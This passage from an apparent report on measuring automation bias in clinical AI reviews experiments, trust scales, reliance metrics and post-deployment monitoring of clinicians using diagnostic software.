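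Rosbach and colleagues, following the method that Goddard and colleagues proposed, divide the number of harmful changes by all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. The resulting 7 per cent is therefore not the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted. If the AI had put a quarter of the images on the wrong side of the 25 per cent line, participants would have seen 140 wrong outputs, and the 38 harmful changes would be 27 per cent of those. If the older studies counted in the same way, clinicians accept considerably more than "6 to 11 per cent" of wrong advice.

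The measure also misses omission errors by clinicians who never formed their own judgement. In a busy department, a doctor may look at the outline first and then have no earlier answer to abandon. The figure also depends on how often the software is wrong, so a program that was never wrong would score zero even if its users accepted everything it displayed.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a finding from a meta-analysis that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 40 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice would raise the number to about 50. This figure is compatible with the earlier one because it measures how much worse clinicians do when the advice is wrong, while the earlier one measures how often a harmful change occurs among all cases.

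### Experience, time pressure, explanations and warnings

More experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating when the AI suggested a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI fell slightly with each step up in years of practice. In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because they had not recruited enough people to compare the groups formally.

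These results do not show that seniority protects clinicians from automation bias. The very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the wrongly marked mammograms correctly, and Povyakalo's analysis suggests that on difficult cases, skilled readers' accuracy could suffer more than other readers'. But a company that tested its X-ray software only on consultants would probably underestimate automation bias among junior doctors, who are more likely to be on duty at night.

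Time pressure had a less obvious effect. Rosbach and colleagues found the same number of harmful changes with and without the countdown, 19 out of 280 assessments in each condition. But the estimates that resulted from those changes were further from the truth with the countdown, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4 without it. Participants also moved more towards the AI's estimate when time was short, and this difference was statistically significant. With so few harmful changes, the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in their frequency. A ten-second countdown is also a crude imitation of the pressure of having many patients waiting.

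Explanations are supposed to help users see when an AI is wrong, but the evidence that they do is poor. In the *JAMA* experiment, the biased model still lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about nine percentage points when it came with explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred to a language model particularly strongly when they saw its explanation first. This is a concern for software that presents a fluent rationale before the doctor has looked at the patient's results.

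Warnings have had mixed results. Qazi's group followed its trial with another, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Unlike in the first trial, one group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers derived this rating from the ratings of three other language models. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the group without them (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

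That result is encouraging, though the interval runs from a trivial effect to a large one. The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the case-by-case light. The light is also an AI output, so if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake and the light turned green, a physician might well accept the wrong advice more readily than with no light.

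A general reminder alone may have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in experments where participants classified tissue samples. The disease, the samples and the AI were all fictitious, which kept prior knowledge from affecting the results but also excluded the expertise a clinician would bring. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier remedies have had little success, including exposure to automation failures, training about automation bias and prompts to verify. It also describes participants who had looked at enough information to see that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway, so a prompt to look again would not have helped them.

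### Contrary results and the neglect of good advice

Some experiments find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts worked on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found it gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work. The survey's explanation is that people don't check an AI when they have no incentive to.

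This is a fair criticism of the general literature on AI advice, and a reason to be careful about applying that literature to hospitals. It does not invalidate the medical experiments, because Jabbour tested clinicians who treat respiratory failure in their jobs and Dratsch tested radiologists reading mammograms. Both groups did worse when the advice was wrong.

A more direct challenge comes from breast screening, where two readers often examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes a person. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. Second readers were apparently more sceptical of the AI than of a colleague, and they also dismissed a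 small number of cancers that it had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent with a human first reader) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting. A second reader's job is to check someone else's reading, which may partly explain the scepticism and isn't the role of an emergency doctor using the X-ray software.

Clinicians can also do worse by ignoring correct AI advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher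 than the physicians with conventional resources, so physicians who accepted its answers would have done much better.

That looks like *under-reliance*, the rejection or neglect of good advice, although some of the gap may be due to how the physicians questioned the model. Rosbach and colleagues likewise say their pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. But always deferring to the model would sometimes give worse results. LUMS reports that in the Pakistani trial with 58 physicians, the AI alone outscored physicians who used it, but physicians did better than the AI in 31 per cent of cases.

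The same group of people, and even the same person, can over-rely on AI advice in some cases and under-rely on it in others. If an experiment included only wrong advice, a doctor who rejected all of it would score well. Experiments therefore need to include correct advice too, and researchers have developed separate measures of over-reliance and under-reliance for the same reason.

### From the experiment to the hospital

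The experiments contain far more errors than most products would. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group, and in 30 per cent of cases after the first ten for Dratsch's radiologists. Harm per hundred patients is much lower in practice, because wrong advice is rarer. If a wrong output raises the rate of incorrect decisions by 12 points, as in Jabbour's experiment, and the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it causes six extra incorrect decisions per thousand cases. But each wrong output may do more harm in practice, because doctors who rarely see the software fail have less reason to check it. The experimental figures are therefore not enough to work out the net effect.

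The cases are artificial too. Participants all get the same tidy written summary, and they can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another scan. Doctors in a hospital can do these things, and might catch some wrong advice before it does harm. On the other hand, doctors in an experiment don't have other patients waiting, so they may have more time to notice errors. Errors that researchers invent may also be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. Jabbour's and Rosbach's groups avoided this problem by using mistakes that models had actually made.

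Clinicians' mistakes in an experiment can't harm patients. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate in practice, which might change how much they rely on an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Responsibility for a real patient would probably make doctors check the AI's advice more, but it could also make them reluctant to overrule software that their hospital has approved.

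Participants in these experiments use the AI only briefly. Jabbour's clinicians spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey, and Qazi's physicians had 75 minutes. Dratsch tried to build trust quickly by starting with ten mammograms on which the AI's advice was correct. This may have worked, but it is a poor substitute for several months of use. Summative usability tests have the same weakness, but the experiments improve on them by ensuring that wrong outputs occur and, in the better designs, by measuring what clinicians would have done without those outputs.

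### What an average leaves out

Ordinary reader studies include a comparison with clinicians working without the software, which Qazi's and Dratsch's experiments lack. However, reader studies usually compare results across all cases, without separating the ones the software got wrong.

The change in a reader study's average accuracy is

change = (1 − e) × g − e × l

where e is the share of cases on which the software is wrong, g is the gain in accuracy when it is right, and l is the loss when it is wrong. In the invented reader study of the X-ray software, doctors gained 13.3 points on the 90 collapsed lungs that it marked and lost 40 points on the ten that it missed. The average therefore rose by 0.9 × 13.3 − 0.1 × 40, or 8 points.

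With the same gain and loss, the average would rise as long as e was below g / (g + l), which is 25 per cent. Software that missed a fifth of collapsed lungs could still improve the total by almost 3 points while doctors did 40 points worse on the cases it missed. As software becomes more accurate, the average depends even less on how doctors respond to its mistakes. If a product is wrong once in a hundred cases, it could make doctors miss every one of those cases and the overall result would fall by at most one point.

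In Rosbach's experiment, the pathologists improved on average with the AI's help, but they also changed 38 correct assessments to wrong ones. The researchers could see both results because they knew what each participant had answered alone, what the AI had suggested and what the right answer was. A company that runs a reader study has all three pieces of information for every image. If 20 doctors each read the ten X-rays on which the software missed a collapsed lung, with and without its help, the company has 200 pairs of readings from which to estimate omission errors. However, these readings come from only ten images, which may not represent the other collapsed lungs that the software would miss.

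## Measuring trust and reliance

The X-ray company can ask doctors how much they trust its software, or infer from their decisions how much they rely on it. Asking takes much less work, because a questionnaire adds only a few minutes to the end of a usability test and doesn't require planted errors or known diagnoses. Its value depends on how closely the answers match what doctors do, especially when the software is wrong.

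### What trust questionnaires ask

Researchers most often measure trust with the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and most of the others are favourable, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, then average all 12.

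Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The ratings fitted two dimensions, one for trust and one for distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same split but could not rule out that it came from the negative wording of some statements. If distrust is separate, the average score can mislead. A doctor who finds the X-ray software dependable but stays wary of it has roughly the right attitude, yet her average would look like moderate trust.

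McGrath and colleagues also tested whether scores on the scale vary with the quality of a product. People in the United States read a short description of an AI product that had performed well or badly. For a medical diagnosis app, their trust averaged 4.7 when it had performed well and 2.7 when it had performed badly. The researchers then picked three statements (being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it) that worked about as well as the full set. A company could repeat these three several times during a session.

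One of the dropped statements was "I am familiar with the system", which had little to do with the others. It would distort the trust score in a summative usability test, where nearly everyone is new to the product. Changing the answer to this statement from 1 to 7 raises the average by half a point, even if trust stays the same.

Trust scores in these studies strongly predicted people's intentions. For the diagnosis app, a statistical model that included trust explained 88 per cent of the variation in how willing people were to follow the app's recommendations. But participants did not use the app. They said whether they could trust it and then whether they would follow it, which is nearly the same question. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions.

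Some newer scales are closer to health care. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents one for members of the public who get health advice from AI. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-statement scale that includes "I would rely on AI without hesitation". The nurses' answers were highly consistent across statements (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, was 0.94). This shows that the statements measure something in common, but not that the score predicts behaviour. The quoted statement is also about AI in general, and answering it requires nurses to predict their own reliance, which they may do badly.

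Trust also depends on the patient's condition. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75 per cent said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44 per cent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. A single overall trust score would not show this difference. In the same survey, 79 per cent agreed that over-reliance on AI is a risk to patients. This suggests they are aware of the problem, but it is not evidence that they avoid it.

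### How well trust predicts behaviour

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured trust and behaviour in the same 223 dermatologists. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their answer. The researchers made the AI's rating wrong for five images and told the dermatologists only that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate. Afterwards the dermatologists rated five statements about the system, such as "I believe in the system."

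Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct advice (a correlation of about 0.24) and less likely to resist its wrong advice (about −0.21). The paper reports these figures as percentages of variance explained, but its test statistics imply that they are correlations and that trust explained only about 6 and 4 per cent of the variance. The correlations may be weak partly because of the behavioural measure, since each dermatologist saw only five wrong outputs.

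The signs of the two correlations matter more than their size because they show that dermatologists with more trust gained more from good advice and lost more to bad advice. Their trust therefore reflected a general readiness to change their minds rather than skill at telling good advice from bad. If the X-ray company redesigned its screen and trust scores rose, the company could not tell from the scores whether the product had become safer or more dangerous.

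*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice. That leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation unexplained, and following advice often is no better a sign of good judgement than trusting it.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust case by case. Their 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each read 21 short cases with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. Trust was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale when the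 recommendation was wrong, so on average the participants sensed some difference, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

The study was a small pilot, and nobody independently checked the participants' professional credentials. It also did not test whether trusting a recommendation less made a participant more likely to reject it. But it gives manufacturers good reason not to treat a drop in trust as a safeguard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly concludes that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

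### How far advice moves an estimate

The simplest behavioural measure for numerical judgements is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the X-ray software displays a probability of collapsed lung. A doctor first puts the chance at 20 per cent, sees the software's figure of 60 per cent, and settles on 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the software's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

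The measure can detect the software's influence even when the diagnosis does not change. If a doctor raises her estimate from 20 to 35 per cent after the software wrongly displays 80, she has moved a quarter of the way to that figure. Her weight is 0.25, and the patient probably still avoids a drain. If another doctor goes from 45 to 55 per cent after the software wrongly displays 85, her weight is also 0.25, but she may now treat a healthy lung. The weight therefore has to be interpreted together with the threshold at which doctors act.

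A weight of advice of 0.75 means the user moved three quarters of the way toward the software's advice, which is good only if the advice was correct. Küper and colleagues calculated the measure separately for correct and wrong advice. The dermatologists in their study moved on average only about a tenth of the way in either case, and slightly further when the advice was correct.

The formula also divides by zero if the initial estimate equals the advice, and if the two are close, small changes in the estimate give extreme values. A doctor who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 64 has a weight of 3. Küper and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the weight to between −1 and 1.

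### Appropriateness of reliance

For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that looks only at cases where the person and the AI first disagree. It consists of two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

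In a hypothetical test, a doctor reads 100 X-rays, first alone and then with the software's answer. In 40 cases, her first answer is wrong and the software's is right. She switches in 30 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In 20 cases, her first answer is right and the software's is wrong. She keeps her answer in 12 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 0.60, and the other eight decisions are over-reliant. In the remaining 40 cases, her first answer and the software's are both right.

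A simple rate of agreement with the software would not show most of this. Her final answer matches the software's in 78 of the 100 cases (40 + 30 + 8), but two other doctors could reach the same figure in very different ways.

| | Switched to correct advice (of 40) | Switched to wrong advice (of 20) | Agreement | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 30 | 8 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
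| Doctor B | 38 | 0 | 78% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Doctor C | 20 | 18 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Doctor B ends with 98 correct answers and Doctor C with 62, but a company that reported only agreement could not tell them apart. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 experiments included agreement as a measure.

Counting every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, overstates it by including errors people had already made before seeing the advice. In Küper's experiment the AI was wrong in 1,115 of 5,352 decisions, and the dermatologist's final answer was wrong in 625 of these (56 per cent). In 543 of the 625, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the advice, and only 82 were changes from right to wrong. The dermatologists kept 487 of the 569 correct answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 86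 per cent. They switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they had first been wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 10 per cent. They therefore lost far more correct answers by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice.

A company needs both ratios because they can move in different directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. Combining the two ratios into one score can make a product look safer than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants with explanations overrode wrong advice no more often than those without (37.7 per cent against 40.0 per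 cent).

Schemmer and colleagues tested their own measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance about the same. Average trust was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour.

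The measure also misses harm that can occur when the AI agrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out these cases because an unchanged answer does not show whether the person relied on the AI. For example, a doctor who sees nothing wrong on an X-ray but has a slight doubt might ask a colleague to look. If the software also leaves the image unmarked, she may drop the doubt and send the patient home. If she missed something, her answer was wrong both times, so this omission error does not count in either ratio.

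Reliance scores are also imprecise when each person makes few decisions. The dermatologists' self-reliance scores were based on 569 decisions, an average of between two and three per person, so a single decision moved a typical participant's score by a third or a half. Group scores are steadier, but a usability test with one seeded wrong output per doctor would give at most 15 usable decisions, and fewer if some doctors misread the image unaided.

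The ratios also have no pass mark. Schemmer and colleagues suggest a demanding standard, under which reliance is appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. In the invented reader study of the X-ray software, doctors working alone found 80 collapsed lungs, the software alone found 90, and doctors using the software found 88. Their reliance would count as inappropriate because they found fewer than the software alone, even though eight more patients got the right diagnosis than when doctors worked without it.

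### Acceptance as signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a different pair of measures and does not require users to answer before seeing the AI's advice. One is how well a user can tell correct advice from wrong advice, and the other is how readily the user accepts advice in general.

The calculation uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, a positive number for more and a negative number for less. If H is the share of correct advice that a doctor accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts, then

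sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A doctor who accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones has z values of about 1.64 and −0.25. Her sensitivity is about 1.90; a sensitivity of 0 would mean that she accepted wrong advice as often as correct advice. Her criterion is about −0.70, and the negative value indicates a tendency to accept. A colleague who accepts 60 per cent of correct outputs and 5 per cent of wrong ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of +0.70. The two are equally good at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones, but the first doctor is more inclined to accept the software's output whether or not it is correct.

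Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion helps the company choose a remedy. If sensitivity is low, doctors can't tell when the software is wrong, and they may need a better view of the image or more information about where the software tends to fail. If sensitivity is good but the criterion is strongly negative, they could catch more errors by being more sceptical, but they would also reject more correct outputs.

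In Choudhury's experiment, slightly more than half of the advice was wrong. Participants accepted about 84 per cent of the correct recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. They had only a modest ability to tell the two apart (a sensitivity of about 0.98) and leaned towards acceptance (a criterion of about −0.49). The researchers counted 50 decisions that participants did not record within a time limit as rejections, and treating these differently would change the figures slightly.

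A negative criterion is not always a bias. Suppose the X-ray software is right 95 per cent of the time, rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong diagnosis, and all wrong diagnoses are equally harmful. A doctor with a sensitivity of 1.90 would then make the fewest mistakes, about 42 per thousand images, with a criterion of about −1.55. She would accept 99 per cent of correct outputs and 73 per cent of wrong ones. With a criterion of −0.70 she would make about 68 mistakes per thousand, because the correct outputs she rejected would outnumber the errors she caught.

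By that calculation, a doctor who accepts most of the software's errors may be acting sensibly. The result changes if some mistakes are much worse than others, such as leaving a collapsed lung untreated. The company therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most before it can say which criterion is safe.

Signal detection measures also have practical limits. If a doctor accepts all the correct outputs or none of the wrong ones, z is infinite and the analyst has to adjust the proportion. With only one or two wrong outputs per doctor, each doctor's values are too imprecise to be of much use. Because the measures don't account for what the doctor would have decided alone, they cannot separate errors the software caused from errors she would have made anyway.

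### The unaided first answer

Weight of advice and Schemmer's ratios both require the doctor to record an answer before seeing the software's. This sequence is normal in laboratory experiments, and 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. It is less natural in a usability test, which should resemble actual use.

Engler (2026) raises this objection in *UX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte*. He is an editor of the paper on which IEC is basing its guidance for AI devices, and he suggests Schemmer's measure as a possible way to evaluate them. But he notes that a first decision without the AI is not always possible or sensible, and that asking people for one changes how thoroughly they think.

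The objection is serious because asking for a first answer may well reduce automation bias. If the X-ray software normally displays its outline as soon as the image opens, a test that withholds the outline until the doctor has given her own answer adds one of the best-known remedies for that bias. Raees and Papangelis list *cognitive forcing*, meaning design features that make people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. Columbia's news office similarly reported that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. A test with first answers would then underestimate over-reliance in the product as sold.

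Committing to an answer could also make people reluctant to change it, whether the AI is right or wrong. This would raise self-reliance and lower AI reliance, which is the pattern the dermatologists in Küper's experiment showed. The experiment can't separate this effect from professional confidence.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their participants, who accepted half of the wrong advice, with these self-reliant dermatologists, and suggest that specialty and task may explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from how the two studies measured reliance. Choudhury's participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so their 50 per cent includes answers that would have been wrong without it. The nearest figure for the dermatologists is 56 per cent, the share of wrong outputs after which their final answer was also wrong. That figure includes some undecided ratings in the middle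 of the scale, which Küper and colleagues counted as incorrect.

A company can compare separate groups of doctors instead of asking each doctor to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Among the cases where the AI was wrong, the dermatologists were wrong 49 per cent of the time before the advice and 56 per cent afterwards. The X-ray company could estimate a rise like this by giving one group of doctors the images alone and another group the software as sold. However, this comparison gives only the net effect. If wrong advice misled ten doctors and prompted three others to look again and correct themselves, the company would see a difference of seven. It would also need more participants, because the results would vary with the doctors in each group as well as with the software.

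Rosbach's pathologists read the same images in two sessions some weeks apart. This design keeps each person's own answer for comparison without interrupting the normal workflow, though some changes will be ordinary inconsistency. Such changes were rare in Küper's single-session design. When the AI agreed with a dermatologist's correct first answer, the dermatologist changed it to a wrong one in 6 of 2,853 cases.

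Engler suggests that comparing one human-AI team directly with another may be necessary. The company could test two versions of its interface with the same seeded errors and see which leads to fewer wrong diagnoses. That is a good way to choose between designs, but doctors could still diagnose those images less accurately with either version than without the software.

The company could also measure how much asking for a first answer changes the results, by asking a random half of the doctors for one and comparing how often each half accepts the same wrong outputs. The objection does not apply to software that always waits for the doctor's own reading, because the first answer is part of the product.

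### Gaze, checking time and spoken reasons

All the behavioural measures described so far use only the doctor's answer, not how the doctor reached it. Measures of the process can show that the doctor did not check the software's output, even when that output is right. This makes them attractive for usability tests, which contain few or no wrong outputs.

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. The X-ray company could use one to compare how long doctors look at the tops of the lungs when they read alone and when the software has left the image unmarked. If 14 of 15 doctors examine that area when reading alone but only eight do with the software, the software has probably changed how they search, whether or not the images contain a pocket of air there. The 2026 usability test of a combined heart and lung monitor used eye tracking only to study how participants operated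 the device.

Eye tracking records what users look at, but not whether they notice it or act on it. In the electronic prescribing study, some participants would have appeared to be careful checkers in eye-tracking data, even though they followed the automation when they had the information to reject it.

The software can record how long a doctor spends checking its output before making a decision, but this time is hard to interpret. An expert may take two seconds to reject an outline drawn around a skin fold, while a confused beginner may stare at it for a minute and then accept it. Many products are also meant to save time, so faster reading may be the intended benefit. Checking time becomes informative when the company compares it with the time taken to read the same image unaided and with the accuracy of the decision.

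In Choudhury's study, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and the rest had no time limit. The two groups accepted almost the same number of wrong recommendations, 189 and 185 out of 374. They read entirely different cases, so the result is weak evidence about time pressure, but it does not support the idea that a clinician with plenty of time will use that time to catch errors.

What people check may matter more than how long they spend checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. For the X-ray software, opening a text box that explains the outline should therefore not count as checking the image.

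Think-aloud sessions can capture reasoning that a yes-or-no record would miss. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or delayed acting on it. A form that offered only "accept" and "reject" would not record these differences. But doctors who have to explain their reasoning aloud may examine an image more carefully than they otherwise would, so the method is better suited to design work than to estimating how often over-reliance occurs.

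Interviewing clinicians after they have used the software does not affect the decisions they made with it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* interviewed clinicians who were piloting a screening model at an online clinic in Denmark. The clinicians described first making sense of the model, then weighing the risks, and then deciding under what conditions to rely on it. Displays of the model's uncertainty helped, as did lists of the factors for and against each prediction. These findings are useful to designers, but they describe deliberate trust, and automation bias often occurs without any decision to rely on the software.

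Engler recommends observing how users interpret an output, recording their errors and then interviewing them about the causes. He thinks introspection matters more with AI because so many of the causes are cognitive, but those are also the causes people are least able to report. Wekenborg and colleagues note that self-reports depend on people's ability to perceive their own internal state, and they suggest adding physiological signals such as heart rate. They also caution that very different causes can produce similar patterns of arousal. A doctor's pulse might rise because she doubts the output or because she has noticed how many patients are waiting.

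### What each measure captures and misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Attitude to the system, and changes in it | Whether the user follows wrong advice |
| Agreement with the AI | How often the final answer matches the output | Whether the output was right, and what the user thought first |
| Weight of advice | How far advice moves a numerical estimate | Whether the move was right, unless split by correctness |
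| Relative AI reliance | Use of correct advice after a wrong first answer | Harm from wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Resistance to wrong advice after a correct first answer | False reassurance when the AI repeats the user's mistake |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Ability to tell correct from wrong advice, and readiness to accept it | What the user would have decided alone |
| Eye tracking | Which areas the user examined | Whether she understood or used what she saw |
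| Time spent checking | How long the user took before deciding | Whether the time went into checking |
| Think-aloud | Reasons the user can state while working | Automatic reliance, and normal behaviour if talking changes it |
| Interview | Misunderstandings and deliberate strategies | Influence of which the user is unaware |

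## Observation of clinicians using AI after deployment

Once hospitals have bought the X-ray software, the company can follow the same doctors for months as they treat real patients. Usability tests and most experiments do not allow this. But the company no longer controls the cases, so it cannot plant errors, and for many patients nobody establishes whether the software was right.

### Why reliance may change with use

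If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a doctor who checks every output finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. If a careful check takes a minute, she spends about 20 minutes for each error she catches, and on a busy night she will probably start to check less. Usually nothing bad happens when she skips a check, so the shortcut seems safe. Strigini and Gadala warn that people who use a very reliable alarm system may fail to react to dangers it does not flag, including ones they would have handled properly without it. They consider this adaptation to the system critical and say the usability standards leave it implicit.

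Seeing the software make an error can restore some of a doctor's caution, but some errors are harder to see. A doctor who examines the lung can see that a false outline is wrong. If the software misses a pocket of air, she finds out only if she or a colleague spots it, or the patient comes back. After a few months she may therefore distrust the outlines but trust unmarked images too much. Commission errors would then become rarer and omission errors more common.

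*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports results consistent with this from a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and used software that flags bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5 per cent agreed that false alarms were acceptably infrequent, but 43.1 per cent agreed that the software rarely missed important bleeds. They may have been right about the misses, though they had less opportunity to notice misses than false alarms. About half trusted the software when it agreed with their interpretation, and only 3.1 per cent when it conflicted. That suggests they would resist a false alarm, but it is less reassuring about cases where the radiologist and the software both miss a bleed.

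Experience can also make checking more efficient. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they had learned where chest X-ray AI tends to go wrong. They rechecked those findings and moved faster through the rest. This is close to appropriate reliance, although a radiologist can only learn from the errors she notices. One participant said people become more accepting of the AI over time.

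*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two surveys, taken six months apart, of radiologists in a department that used software to find blood clots in the lungs. The share who said the software made them feel more secure rose from 46 to 78 per cent. But support for keeping the software fell from 62 to 56 per cent, and the share who thought hiring another resident would be more useful rose from 71 to 89 per cent. These findings are self-reported, so they are evidence of changing attitudes rather than of what radiologists do when the software is wrong.

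### Three months of accept and reject decisions

Software can log whether a user accepts each output, which gives a record of behaviour over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested such a log at two large hospital organisations in the UK's National Health Service. Eight readers each reviewed 180 past chest X-rays with the output of one of two commercial AI products, in ten sessions over three months. They accepted an output only if they agreed with all its findings. Otherwise they rejected it and chose a reason from a list.

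At one organisation, the readers were experienced radiographers qualified to report X-rays. They accepted about 72 per cent of outputs at the start, and this rate did not change significantly. At the other, the readers were senior trainee radiologists. Their estimated acceptance rate, based on the statistical model, rose from about 71 per cent in the first session to 83 per cent in the tenth (p = 0.02).

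Luis and colleagues say in their abstract that the rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but in their results they say that without known diagnoses they cannot distinguish automation bias from justified trust. The cautious reading is right, because the trainees may have stopped checking, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right and stopped rejecting good outputs. The researchers also did not account for image difficulty, so easier images in later sessions could explain the rise.

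The contrast between the two groups is also hard to interpret. The trainees did the reviews alongside their normal duties and on-call work, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. Each group had only four readers. One trainee's acceptance rose and another's fell, but both stayed within the limits the researchers had set for chance variation. The study was a simulation using old images, so no patient's treatment depended on the decisions. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

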